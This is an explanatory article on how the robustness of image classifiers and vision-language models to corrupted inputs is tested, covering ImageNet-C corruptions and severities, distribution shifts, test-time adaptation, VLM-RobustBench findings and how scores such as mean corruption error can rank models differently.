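# Robustness of deployed AI models to noisy and corrupted input streams: how it is tested and what the tests show

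## What noisy inputs and corrupted streams are

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on inputs much like those it learned from, such as sharp photographs, clean recordings and correctly typed questions. In use, lenses get dirty, microphones pick up traffic, and people mistype. Robustness to corrupted inputs is how well a model keeps giving correct answers under such conditions. Speech researchers have had noisy test recordings since at least 2000, because speech systems are often used amid street noise and background chatter. Image classification, in which a model assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, got its standard test later. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which consists of the test photographs from the widely used ImageNet recognition task after software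 has degraded them with noise, blur, weather effects and compression.

### A wildlife camera

A camera trap is a heat- or motion-activated camera that biologists leave in one place to record animals. A classifier names the species in each frame. Because nobody composes the pictures, an animal may be out of focus, badly lit, half hidden by a bush, or so close that only a flank is visible (Beery, Morris and Perona, 2019, *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset*). *Efficient Method for Categorize Animals in the Wild* (2019) also lists rain, snow and dust on the lens, weeds growing in front of it, and malfunctions that discolour the image.

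Many camera-trap frames show no animal. Wind or heat rising from the ground can set off the sensor, according to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), and an animal can walk out of view while the camera is still shooting. Beery and colleagues report that something other than an animal, such as a passing car or a hiker, triggers up to 70% of photographs in some locations.

Conditions at a single camera also change over time. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) assembled records from 546 cameras, each covering at least six months, during which seasons, weather and plant growth changed the background. They ran BioCLIP 2, a recent model that can recognise more than 800,000 species, on all of them without any local training. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and was between 50% and 80% at another 162.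 Corruption explains only part of this variation, because the sites also differ in their animals and scenery. Whatever the cause, a single accuracy figure for this model would be a poor guide to its performance at any particular camera.

### What counts as a corruption

A corruption is a degradation of an input that was not chosen to fool the model and that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Fog in a photo of a deer, for example, doesn't change the correct label. Most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C imitate the effects of physical causes, such as random grain from poor light, motion blur from a moving camera, and stray coloured pixels from errors in transmitted bits. Each comes in five strengths, called severities, numbered 1 to 5. *MNIST-C* (2019), a corrupted set of handwritten digits, requires that a person looking at a corrupted digit still perceive the same label.

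Like a corruption, an adversarial perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, define it by three conditions: the altered input is still a legitimate input, its true label is unchanged, and the classifier gets it wrong. It differs from a corruption in its origin. An attacker searches for a change that makes a particular classifier fail, whereas a corruption such as fog is the same whichever classifier receives the image.

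The size of a change to an image is a poor guide to whether the image still shows the same thing. Muthukumar and colleagues altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with the same maximum change to any pixel value, 240 out of 255. The photograph still showed a rose hip after grain, motion blur or a shift in colour saturation, but the fourth alteration turned it into a picture of something else.

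An image can also fall outside the task, meaning that none of the classifier's labels is correct for it. A camera-trap photo of a hiker is an example if the classifier has no label for people. Whether an image falls outside the task depends on the labels as much as on the image. The camera-trap data that Beery and colleagues used for training includes the label "empty", so a frame of waving grass has a correct label there, but it would have none if the classifier had only species labels.

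"Corruption" and "noise" can also refer to wrong labels on intact training inputs, as when an annotator tags coyotes as dogs. A model that is robust to corrupted inputs need not be robust to wrong labels, as the image model DINOv3 illustrates. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the largest version had the best ImageNet-C error score of the models compared, 19.6 against 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2. But when *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) added increasing shares of false labels to X-ray training data, a smaller DINOv3 fell from first to last of three starting models by the time 40% of labels were noisy. The two experiments differ in model size and task, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows why a claim of robustness to corruption needs to specify what was corrupted.

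The usual way to put the definition into symbols is covariate shift. Write x for an input, y for its correct answer, and P for how often things occur, in training and in use. Covariate shift means

P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_use(y | x).

The inputs look different, and the rule that links an input to its answer stays as it was. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, give the example of wildfire smoke, which casts an orange haze over familiar objects without turning them into other objects. Three other shifts appear alongside it in the survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. Applied to the camera, they look like this:

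| Shift | What changes | What stays | At the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(x) | P(y given x) | Fog settles over the clearing |
| Label | P(y) | P(x given y) | Deer move away for the winter and turn up less often |
| Conditional | P(x given y) | P(y) | Deer are as common as before, but most are now fawns |
| Concept | P(y given x) | P(x) | Zoologists split one species into two, so old pictures need new names |

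The rows overlap. Fog changes how a deer looks in a frame but not how common deer are, so it also fits the conditional row. Wrong training labels resemble the last row. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) describes them as a case where P(x) stays the same and P(y | x) changes, the reverse of covariate shift.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that several of these usually occur together in the field. Jeon and colleagues found that both the backgrounds and the mix of species at their cameras changed from one interval to the next. A corruption benchmark adds only degradation to the same photographs and keeps their labels, so any loss of accuracy must come from the degradation. However, real cameras rarely face such an isolated change.

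### When the correct answer does not survive

Blur a photograph hard enough and nobody can name the object. Is that still a corruption?

In the extreme case, a blur is so strong that every photograph becomes the same grey rectangle. The input then carries no information about the answer, and P(y | x) becomes P(y), the frequency of each class. No model can do better than naming the most common class every time, which gives 0.1% accuracy with a thousand equally common classes. Because the blur has removed the relationship between input and answer, this case falls outside the definitions of both corruption and covariate shift, but the benchmark still scores each answer against the original label.

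Real test images lie somewhere between a lightly blurred picture and a plain grey rectangle. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how much corruption people can tolerate before they stop recognizing what an image shows. They showed corrupted images to 7,718 people for a fifth of a second each and asked them to pick one of 16 categories. They used a standard measure of image quality to place every image on a scale from 0 (the original) to 1 (all visual information destroyed). As corruption increased, human accuracy fell slowly at first and then, past a turning point, quickly.

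None of the 21 models in the study matched human accuracy over the whole range. Under heavy random grain, though, the three best models overtook people beyond about 0.85 on the scale, where people could mostly no longer identify the right class. People saw each image for only a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time. "A person can still name it" is therefore a sensible but slightly conservative design rule, because an image that fails it can still contain enough information to identify the class.

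*SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5, the highest level in ImageNet-C, because the degradation often hides the object and makes classification impractical. Much of the work on self-updating models, however, tests only at severity 5. The errors at that level include some that a better model would avoid and some on images that can no longer be classified, and nobody has a reliable count of the second group. It is therefore safest to treat the accuracy lost at severity 5 as an upper limit on what a better model could recover.

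### Two meanings of "noisy"

Some researchers use "noisy" to describe degraded inputs, such as a grainy photograph or a recording with hiss, while others use it to describe streams that contain items that do not belong in them.

The second usage comes largely from *SoTTA*, in which Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023) call a sample noisy if it lies outside the data the model is supposed to handle. They chose "noisy", although the word already had several meanings, because "out-of-distribution" also covers corrupted images, which the model should learn to handle. *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which a sample is noisy if its class is missing from the task's list.

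The two definitions differ on some cases. Gong and colleagues include adversarially altered images and a fallen leaf covering the lens among inputs that don't belong, but a leaf that covers only a corner would pass for an ordinary corruption. They call inputs that do belong "benign", which can mislead because the benign images in their experiments are themselves corrupted, at severity 5.

A corrupted input is one that has been degraded. A contaminated stream mixes the inputs of interest with others that are foreign to the task. A benign sample is an input in that stream that belongs to the task, whether it is clean or degraded. A wildlife camera can face both problems on a foggy afternoon, when fog degrades its images and passing hikers add images that are foreign to its task.

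### The stream, and models that change along it

A deployed model receives its inputs in sequence, as a test stream, whereas a researcher can process the files in a benchmark in any order. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) writes the stream as a sequence of batches B₁, B₂, … , B_T, each holding n unlabeled inputs, where the length T is usually unknown. Sreeram and colleagues add that in an "online" setting the system must give its final answer for the current input before it sees the next one, so it cannot, for example, wait for a clearer frame of the same animal and then correct itself.

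Shuffling a stream's files removes two features of the stream, which *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) formally separates. First, the input distribution P_t can change with time t, as when mist thickens over a morning. Second, neighbouring inputs can resemble each other more than they would by chance. For example, a deer that stops to graze in front of a camera shooting about once a second will fill many consecutive frames, all of the same class.

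Neither feature affects the total score of a fixed model, at least one that treats each input separately. Its parameters θ are the same for the first frame and the millionth, so any ordering of the frames yields the same number of correct answers. A self-updating model is different. It starts from the source model, meaning the trained model as shipped, with parameters θ₀, and after each batch x_t it takes a small step:

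θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α ∇L(x_t; θ_t).

Here α is the step size, and L is a quantity the model can compute without the correct answers, such as the uncertainty of its predictions. Updating a model this way is called test-time adaptation (TTA). Each answer then depends on earlier inputs, so an hour of bad data can change how the model handles later data.

Updating a model can make it less accurate, even with labelled data, which test-time adaptation doesn't have. Jeon and colleagues retrained their species model at each camera on all the labelled pictures collected so far, then tested it on the following period. Across 20 cameras that they report individually, average accuracy fell from 75.8% with the original model to 53.2% with naive retraining. A more careful method, which changed fewer parameters and compensated for rare species, reached 82.2%.

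### Average case and worst case

Accuracy "under corruption" needs one more decision, because there are many corruptions and a model may handle some of them far better than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average. For a classifier f and a set of corruptions c, it is

E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

the chance of a correct answer on a corrupted input, averaged over the corruptions. Ideally the average would weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. In practice nobody knows those frequencies, and the benchmark's summary score counts its 15 types equally. Adversarial robustness is a worst-case quantity. In the form that Muthukumar and colleagues use, it is the probability that the classifier gives the right label for x under every permitted change δ, so a single successful δ counts as a failure.

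ResNet-50, a small convolutional network from 2015, classifies 76.1% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs correctly, but about 18% of those in ImageNet-C at severity 5. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) reports this drop in a results table, and Sreeram and colleagues still open their paper with it in 2026. The 18% is an average over 15 corruptions. In the same table, accuracy is 58.9% under changed brightness and 1.8% under impulse noise, which adds stray coloured pixels.

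Current models are much more robust. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested the spatial and physical reasoning of ten recent vision-language models (VLMs, which answer text questions about pictures) on images with increasing amounts of grain. At the strongest setting, the models lost between 0.1 and 6.1 percentage points. These results are not directly comparable with those from ImageNet-C because the task and noise levels differ, and grain is only one kind of corruption.

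Over a wider range of corruptions, the gap between average and worst case is still large. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models on 133 combinations of corruption and severity. Qwen3-VL-30B answered 90.7% of questions correctly on clean images from a general visual test. Its average loss across all 133 settings works out to about 1.7 points, but the worst setting lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points. That setting is the worst on a fixed list of ordinary degradations, which is a much milder standard than corruption chosen by an attacker. A user whose images all had that degradation would see the 29-point loss rather than the average.

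## Which corruptions are used and how their strength is set

Most tests of image robustness use a program to damage clean pictures. The tester chooses the kinds of damage and the strength of each. ImageNet-C offered a ready-made list of both in 2019, and many later tests use or adapt it.

### The construction of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich took the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and applied 15 corruption types to each, in four groups:

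| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (grain in poor light), shot noise (uneven arrival of light), impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom (a camera moving towards the object) |
| Weather | Snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion (stretching of small regions), pixelation, JPEG compression |

With five severities per type, each photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The full set has 15 × 5 × 50,000 = 3.75 million images, according to *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019). Where possible, the program varies the corruption within a level, so every foggy picture has different fog. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a noisy image also has slight compression damage.

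Researchers are not supposed to train models on these 15 corruptions, because a good score might then show only that the model had learned those particular effects. For development, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four others, one per group: speckle noise (which is stronger in bright areas), Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

Testing on a varied list of corruptions also reveals remedies that help with one corruption but hurt with others. When Hendrycks and Dietterich cleaned images with a noise-removal program before giving them to a ResNet-50, the model's overall error under corruption rose. They suggest that the program removed fine detail from images that had no noise.

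### Three generators

The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, including the settings for each severity level. The settings below are for full-size ImageNet images.

For Gaussian noise, the program rescales pixel values so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. It then draws a random number ε for each colour channel of each pixel, adds it, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1:

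x′ = clip(x + ε, 0, 1), with ε ~ N(0, σ²).

The standard deviation of the noise is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at severities 1 to 5. About 19% of mid-grey values (0.5) end up at 0 or 1 at severity 5, and practically none do at severity 1.

Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a short line, at a random angle of up to 45 degrees either way. The weights follow a bell curve centred on the original pixel. The line is 21 pixels long at severity 1, 31 at severities 2, 3 and 4, and 41 at severity 5. The curve's width (standard deviation) grows with each severity, from 3 pixels to 5, 8, 12 and 15. Severities 2 to 4 therefore differ only in the weights, and a pixel at the end of the line counts about 1% as much as the central one at severity 2 and 46% as much at severity 4. YAMLE's developers rewrote this generator, so its output may differ a little from the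 published images.

JPEG compression is the simplest of the three and involves no randomness. The program saves the picture as a JPEG file at quality 25, 18, 15, 10 or 7, where lower numbers mean stronger compression, and opens it again.

### Predictions that change from frame to frame

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-P in the same paper as ImageNet-C. ImageNet-P tests whether a model's answers stay the same when the picture barely changes, while ImageNet-C tests whether they are correct. Each ImageNet-P test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames made from one photograph. In most sequences, each frame slightly alters the one before it, for example by brightening the picture, tilting it or sliding it sideways by a pixel. The main set has ten kinds of change.

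The score is the flip probability, the chance that a classifier f gives different top answers to two neighbouring frames:

FP = P( f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1}) ).

In noise sequences, each frame is a separate noisy copy, so the model's prediction is compared with its prediction for the clean first frame instead of the previous frame. When the picture's scale changed slightly, the prediction of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, which would be between four and five changes over 30 steps. Flip probability is useful only alongside accuracy, because its formula doesn't include the correct label and a model that repeats one wrong answer throughout gets a perfect score.

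### The same recipe for other tasks

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) lists similar benchmarks for object detection, scene classification and eye tracking. For object detection, in which a model also has to locate things in the picture, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues extended the ImageNet-C code to pictures of any size and shape. Their package is available from PyPI, the public index of Python software.

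Some fields need a different list of corruptions. *Benchmarking PathCLIP for Pathology Image Analysis* (2024) uses seven corruptions at four severities on microscope images of tissue. Blur represents a badly focused microscope, and colour changes represent differences in staining and scanning. For VLMs, *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) applies noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions to the images in existing question-answering benchmarks and leaves the questions unchanged.

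Corruptions can overlap in what they test, so a long list may be less varied than it looks. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* cites evidence that training on camera shake also helps with defocus, and that robustness to one kind of noise correlates with robustness to others. The three noise types in ImageNet-C measure similar abilities but make up a fifth of an equally weighted average. For this reason, *Know What You do not Know* (2025), a study of how well VLMs judge their own uncertainty, keeps only one noise type.

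### What a severity level means

ImageNet-C sets severity levels separately for each corruption, so level 3 fog is not necessarily as hard as level 3 noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that the corruption types differ in difficulty. AlexNet, the 2012 network they use for reference, gets 43.5% of clean images wrong. Averaged over the five levels, its error is 56.5% under changed brightness, 81.9% under fog, 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 92.3% under impulse noise. The benchmark's summary score compensates by dividing a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's, but a plain accuracy figure "at severity 3" does not correct for these differences.

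Even two kinds of noise can differ in their effect at the same severity level. In *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise visibly lowers the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, from severity 3, while shot noise does so only from severity 4.

Some corruptions change in kind as well as strength between severity levels. In YAMLE's copy of the code, the saturation corruption reduces colour at levels 1 and 2 and exaggerates it at levels 3 to 5. Spatter is water at the first three levels and mud at the last two. A model could do worse at spatter level 4 than at level 3 because it copes badly with any amount of mud.

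The numbers also change meaning between benchmarks. Small pictures get milder settings, and Saxena and colleagues use their own scale of low, mid and high in VLM-RobustBench:

| Benchmark | Gaussian noise, σ | JPEG quality |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, levels 1 to 5 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 |
| Same code for 32-pixel images, levels 1 to 5 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 80, 65, 58, 50, 40 |
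| VLM-RobustBench, low, mid, high | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 | 80, 50, 20 |

The "high" settings for noise and compression in VLM-RobustBench both fall between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. The comparison is rough, because noise with the same σ degrades a small image more than a large one. Still, a claim that VLMs tolerate strong noise or compression depends heavily on which benchmark defines "strong".

Researchers have tried several ways to make severity levels comparable. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that image-quality studies aim for steps that look equal to a viewer, whereas corruption benchmarks usually change a software setting in steps. Shen and colleagues used a perceptual scale to compare models with people. It suits that comparison, but a change that people hardly notice may still be hard for a model. *CLEAR* (2026) uses the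 same three strengths, 0.23, 0.45 and 0.90, for all 16 of its corruptions. This makes the labels uniform, but the amount of blur that corresponds to 0.45 still had to be chosen.

Another approach sets severity by how much the model's score drops. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries several severities on 200 questions and picks the lowest one that reduces the score by at least 15 percentage points, or the highest if none does. On the full question sets, 47 of 57 combinations of model, benchmark and degradation met this target, allowing for sampling error. Because this method makes the losses roughly equal across models, it works well for comparing repairs but can't show which model is more robust.

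How much harm a blur does also depends on where it falls, which a strength setting doesn't capture. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) blurred selected parts of scientific charts. GPT-5.2's quality score was 91.6 on the original charts, 88.9 when the blurred part could be worked out from the rest of the chart, and 81.7 when it couldn't.

### Mild damage that costs more than strong damage

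VLM-RobustBench, published in March 2026, tests severity across an unusually wide range of corruptions. Saxena and colleagues applied 42 corruptions at three severity levels each, plus seven on/off changes such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 49 types and 133 settings. They tested 11 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results come from the nine that answered directly. The other two are versions of Qwen that write out their reasoning before answering.

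The multiple-choice questions come from MMBench, which tests general visual understanding, and MMMU-Pro, which is set at the level of professional exams. When the researchers removed the pictures altogether, the nine models' average accuracy fell from 88% to about 41% on MMBench, but only from 36% to 24% on MMMU-Pro. A corruption that destroyed every picture would therefore lower average accuracy on MMMU-Pro by about 12 points, so small drops there are weak evidence of how well a model interprets images.

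On MMBench, glass blur at its mildest setting lowered scores by 8.1 points on average. Strong darkening, which cuts brightness to a tenth, lowered them by 1.6. The 1.6 figure is doubtful because a more detailed table in the paper gives a drop of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models alone, but that is still well below the 7.0 points they lost to mild glass blur. The largest losses came from enlarging the picture ("upsampling"), which lowered scores by 26 to 34 points depending on the model, and from elastic distortion, which lowered them by 23 to 29.

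| Points lost on MMBench (low / mid / high) | Qwen3-VL, three models | InternVL3.5, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models interpret content well but are spatially fragile. They suspect the cause is that most VLMs cut a picture into small square patches. Glass blur and elastic distortion rearrange what is inside a patch, while darkening leaves the arrangement intact. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

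The settings suggest another explanation for one of the most striking results, the one for glass blur. This corruption swaps nearby pixels and smooths the picture. Saxena and colleagues list only the amount of smoothing for each level, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If the swapping stays the same, extra smoothing would hide the jagged edges that swapping creates, and the "high" setting might be the easier one. ImageNet-C avoids this problem by also increasing the distance over which pixels move, from one pixel to four.

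The 34-point loss from upsampling is harder to interpret, and surprising, because enlarging a picture removes nothing from it. The paper says that pictures were enlarged up to six times, but not what was done with them afterwards. If the program cropped them back to their original size, only about 3% of the scene would remain at the largest setting, and many questions could not be answered from the picture. If it passed on the whole enlarged picture, the result would point to a serious weakness in how the models handle image size.

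The paper also reports how often a milder level of corruption lowers accuracy more than the next level up. This happened in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. A one-question difference is enough to count, and the researchers used only a fifth of each benchmark (869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro). Based on how many answers changed in each direction, the margin of error for one model's loss at the middle level is about 1.5 points on MMBench and 2 points on MMMU-Pro. The average loss at that level on MMMU-Pro was only 0.9 points. If severity had no effect, chance alone would produce a reversal in about five of six cases, ignoring ties. The MMMU-Pro figure is therefore weak evidence about severity. The glass blur result is much stronger evidence, because low severity did more harm than high severity in all four model families.

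Reasoning before answering did not make the models more robust. Under the strongest upsampling, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 8.9 points on MMMU-Pro when it answered directly, while the reasoning version lost 23.1. The reasoning version also had a much higher clean accuracy, 50.0% against 35.2%, so a larger drop was possible.

### Larger and newer models

VLM-RobustBench tests models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, well below the frontier. Tests of more capable models cover fewer corruptions, and their results depend on the corruption strength chosen.

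*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) compares six proprietary models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with eight open ones. On clean inputs, the proprietary models scored 75% to 84% and the open models 64% to 74%. Under image noise at level 70 on the paper's own scale, the proprietary models lost 11.6 points on average and the open models lost 11.3, so the gap between the groups barely changed. The proprietary models held up better under milder corruptions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro even scored slightly higher on five kinds of damaged image than on clean ones.

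*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) shows that the choice of noise strength can determine whether a model appears immune to noise or badly affected by it. The paper tests GLM-5.3, a large language model, with an added component that lets it take in images. On MMMU-Pro, Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.10, the strongest value in VLM-RobustBench, made no measurable difference. In a smaller trial, σ = 0.25 lowered the score by 5.6 points and σ = 0.50 lowered it by 9.4. ImageNet-C's severity 5 lies between those two noise levels. At σ = 1.0, where the typical noise is as large as the whole range from black to white, accuracy on the full set fell from 62.7% to 41.3%.

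The same corruptions tend to be hard for different models. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of video understanding with 12 corruptions, an obstructing layer of glass caused the largest loss for all 23 open models, and defocus came second for 22 of them. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested whether models could predict how much accuracy they would lose as images got worse. For nearly every model, the average loss of other models was a better forecast than its own prediction. The errors of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points larger than that forecast's, compared with an average of 15 points larger for the open models. These results suggest that a practical way to set severity is to measure the average loss each level of a corruption causes across a panel of models and give levels with similar losses the same number. The panel would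 need updating as models improve, and the averages would hide differences between model families. For instance, strong shot noise in VLM-RobustBench lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' by 5.1.

### Changes that can alter the correct answer

In VLM-RobustBench, turning a picture upside down lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 corruptions caused at high severity. Inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative, lowered scores by 10.1 points, and mirroring the picture left to right lowered them by 6.9.

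Whether flips and colour inversion count as corruptions depends on the question. Turning a picture of a dog upside down doesn't change which animal it shows, and a camera can end up mounted the wrong way round. But mirroring a picture changes which of two people stands on the left, and inverting its colours turns a white shirt black. Saxena and colleagues kept the original questions and answers for every setting, so a model that correctly describes the inverted shirt as black is marked wrong. Among MMBench's categories, the largest average loss, 5.3 points, was on questions about image style, which inversion and several of the other colour effects can change.

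Part of the 10 points therefore comes from a flaw in the test, and the published averages don't show how much. The losses on upside-down and inverted pictures are best read as sensitivity to unusual images until someone repeats the test with questions whose correct answers stay the same when the picture is altered.

*Know What You do not Know* leaves out motion blur and zoom blur because they too may change what a picture means. A parked car with motion blur looks as if it is driving, which matters if the task is to say what the car is doing but not if it is to name the object.

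### Several degradations at once

Real corruptions often occur together. In dim light, a long exposure reduces noise but blurs anything that moves, while a short exposure leaves more noise. *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (2022) studies this combination of low light and motion. Saving or sending the photo then usually adds compression. ImageNet-C and VLM-RobustBench apply one corruption at a time, so neither measures the effect of combining them.

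One obstacle to testing corruptions in pairs is the number of combinations. The 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C form 105 pairs, and with five severities for each corruption in a pair, they make 2,625 settings. Applying every setting to all 50,000 photographs would produce about 131 million images.

The order in which corruptions are applied also affects their strength. If a program adds severity-5 Gaussian noise and then blurs the image by averaging 31 pixels with equal weight, the averaging divides the spread of independent noise by √31, or about 5.6. This reduces σ from 0.38 to less than 0.07, which is weaker than severity 1. If the program blurs first, all of the noise remains. In a camera, motion smears the light before the sensor records it, and much of the noise arises in the sensor, so a realistic simulation would blur first, then add noise, then compress.

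In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied several random degradations to each training image, drawn from four stages that they call acquisition, transmission, environment and post-processing. Compression belongs to transmission, while darkness and noise belong to environment, the next stage. If the program follows that order, it adds noise after compressing the image, whereas in a camera the noise comes before compression.

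*SpaceDG* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, uses six mixtures modelled on real situations, such as haze in a long-distance view. Each combines one main degradation at its usual strength with others at a milder level. The tested model averaged 37.0% accuracy across the six, and training on degraded images raised its accuracy. Finding out whether the milder degradations made things much worse than the main one alone would require testing each component by itself as well as the mixture.

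Some tests combine degradations without studying the effect of combining them. In *Which Source Wins?* (2026), the lowest degraded level is a light blur, the next adds noise to a stronger blur, and the highest also reduces contrast. The levels plausibly progress from a good picture to a bad one, but when accuracy drops between two levels, the cause could be the stronger blur, the added effect, or the two acting together.

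## How robustness is scored

Testing a model on ImageNet-C yields 75 error rates, one for each corruption type at each severity. Researchers condense these into one or two numbers, and two sensible methods can rank two models in opposite orders.

### The scores and their formulas

In this table, E(c,s) is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, E_clean is its error rate on the original inputs, and Acc is accuracy, or 1 − E. "Ref" marks the same quantities for a reference model. Sums are over the severity levels s.

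| Score | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under corruption | Acc(c,s) = 1 − E(c,s) | How often is the model right on such inputs? |
| Drop | Δ(c,s) = Acc_clean − Acc(c,s) | How many points does the corruption cost? |
| Corruption error (CE) | Σ E(c,s) / Σ E_ref(c,s) | How do its errors compare with the reference model's? |
| Mean corruption error (mCE) | average of CE over corruption types | The same, over the whole list |
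| Relative CE | Σ [E(c,s) − E_clean] / Σ [E_ref(c,s) − E_ref,clean] | Does it lose more or less than the reference model? |
| Relative mCE | average of relative CE over corruption types | The same, over the whole list |
| Worst-case drop | largest Δ(c,s) | How bad is the worst setting in the test? |
| Severe-failure rate | share of settings where Δ(c,s) > 0.1 × Acc_clean | How often does the model lose over a tenth of its accuracy? |

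Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the four corruption-error scores, with AlexNet as the reference. None of the scores in the table measures response time.

mCE measures a model's error relative to AlexNet's, though it is easy to mistake for a raw error rate because it is a percentage. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but multiplying its corruption errors by AlexNet's published error rates gives an average raw error of about 61%, compared with 79% for AlexNet.

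Relative mCE measures how much corruption raises a model's error above its error on clean images. ResNet-50 scores 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. Its accuracy falls by about 37 points under corruption and AlexNet's by about 35, although ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the improvement in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from better general accuracy. But a model can become more robust without becoming more accurate on clean images. DenseNet-121, another network of that period, makes more clean errors than ResNet-50 (25.6%), yet it has an mCE of 73.4% and a lower relative mCE, 92.8%.

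### When the scores disagree

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two models, with these invented results for one corruption:

| | Clean error | Corrupted error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 40% | 40/80 = 50% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Model B | 30% | 45% | 45/80 = 56% | 15/40 = 37.5% |
| Reference | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Lower is better in every column. A has the lower corruption error and B has the lower relative corruption error, because B is less accurate on clean inputs but loses less accuracy when they are corrupted.

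The buyer should choose A. If a share p of the inputs is corrupted, A gets 20 + 20p percent of answers wrong and B gets 30 + 15p percent wrong. A therefore makes fewer mistakes at every value of p, from all clean inputs (20% against 30%) to all corrupted inputs (40% against 45%). A buyer cares about the number of wrong answers on the inputs the system will receive, and corruption error ranks models by that number for each corruption.

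Relative corruption error is useful to a buyer if conditions might be worse than those in the test. If a stronger corruption doubled both models' accuracy losses, each would be wrong 60% of the time, and B would probably do better under any corruption stronger than that. Researchers also need relative corruption error to tell whether a new training method reduces the harm from corruption or just makes the model more accurate overall. Effective robustness, which compares a model with others of similar clean accuracy, serves the same purpose. Relative corruption error alone is a poor basis for a purchase, since a model that gives the same answer to every input scores zero.

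### Models that barely use the image

Something close to that extreme case occurs in tests of VLMs, because blurring the image costs nothing to a model that answers from the text alone. To correct for this, Saxena and colleagues use their test without images to define a model's visual gain as

VG = Acc_clean − Acc_no image.

They then divide the drop by this gain. Confusingly, they call the result relative corruption error too, although it involves no reference model:

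RCE = Δ / VG × 100%.

An RCE of 100% means the corruption has cancelled the whole benefit of having the image. Above 100%, the model would do better with no image.

Here are three invented models:

| | Clean | No image | Corrupted | Drop | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the image heavily | 90% | 40% | 80% | 10 points | 20% |
| Uses it a little | 50% | 40% | 45% | 5 points | 50% |
| Ignores it | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points | undefined (0/0) |

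The model that ignores the image is the most robust of the three when judged by the drop. RCE ranks the first model above the second but cannot score the third, so testers also need to report the visual gain.

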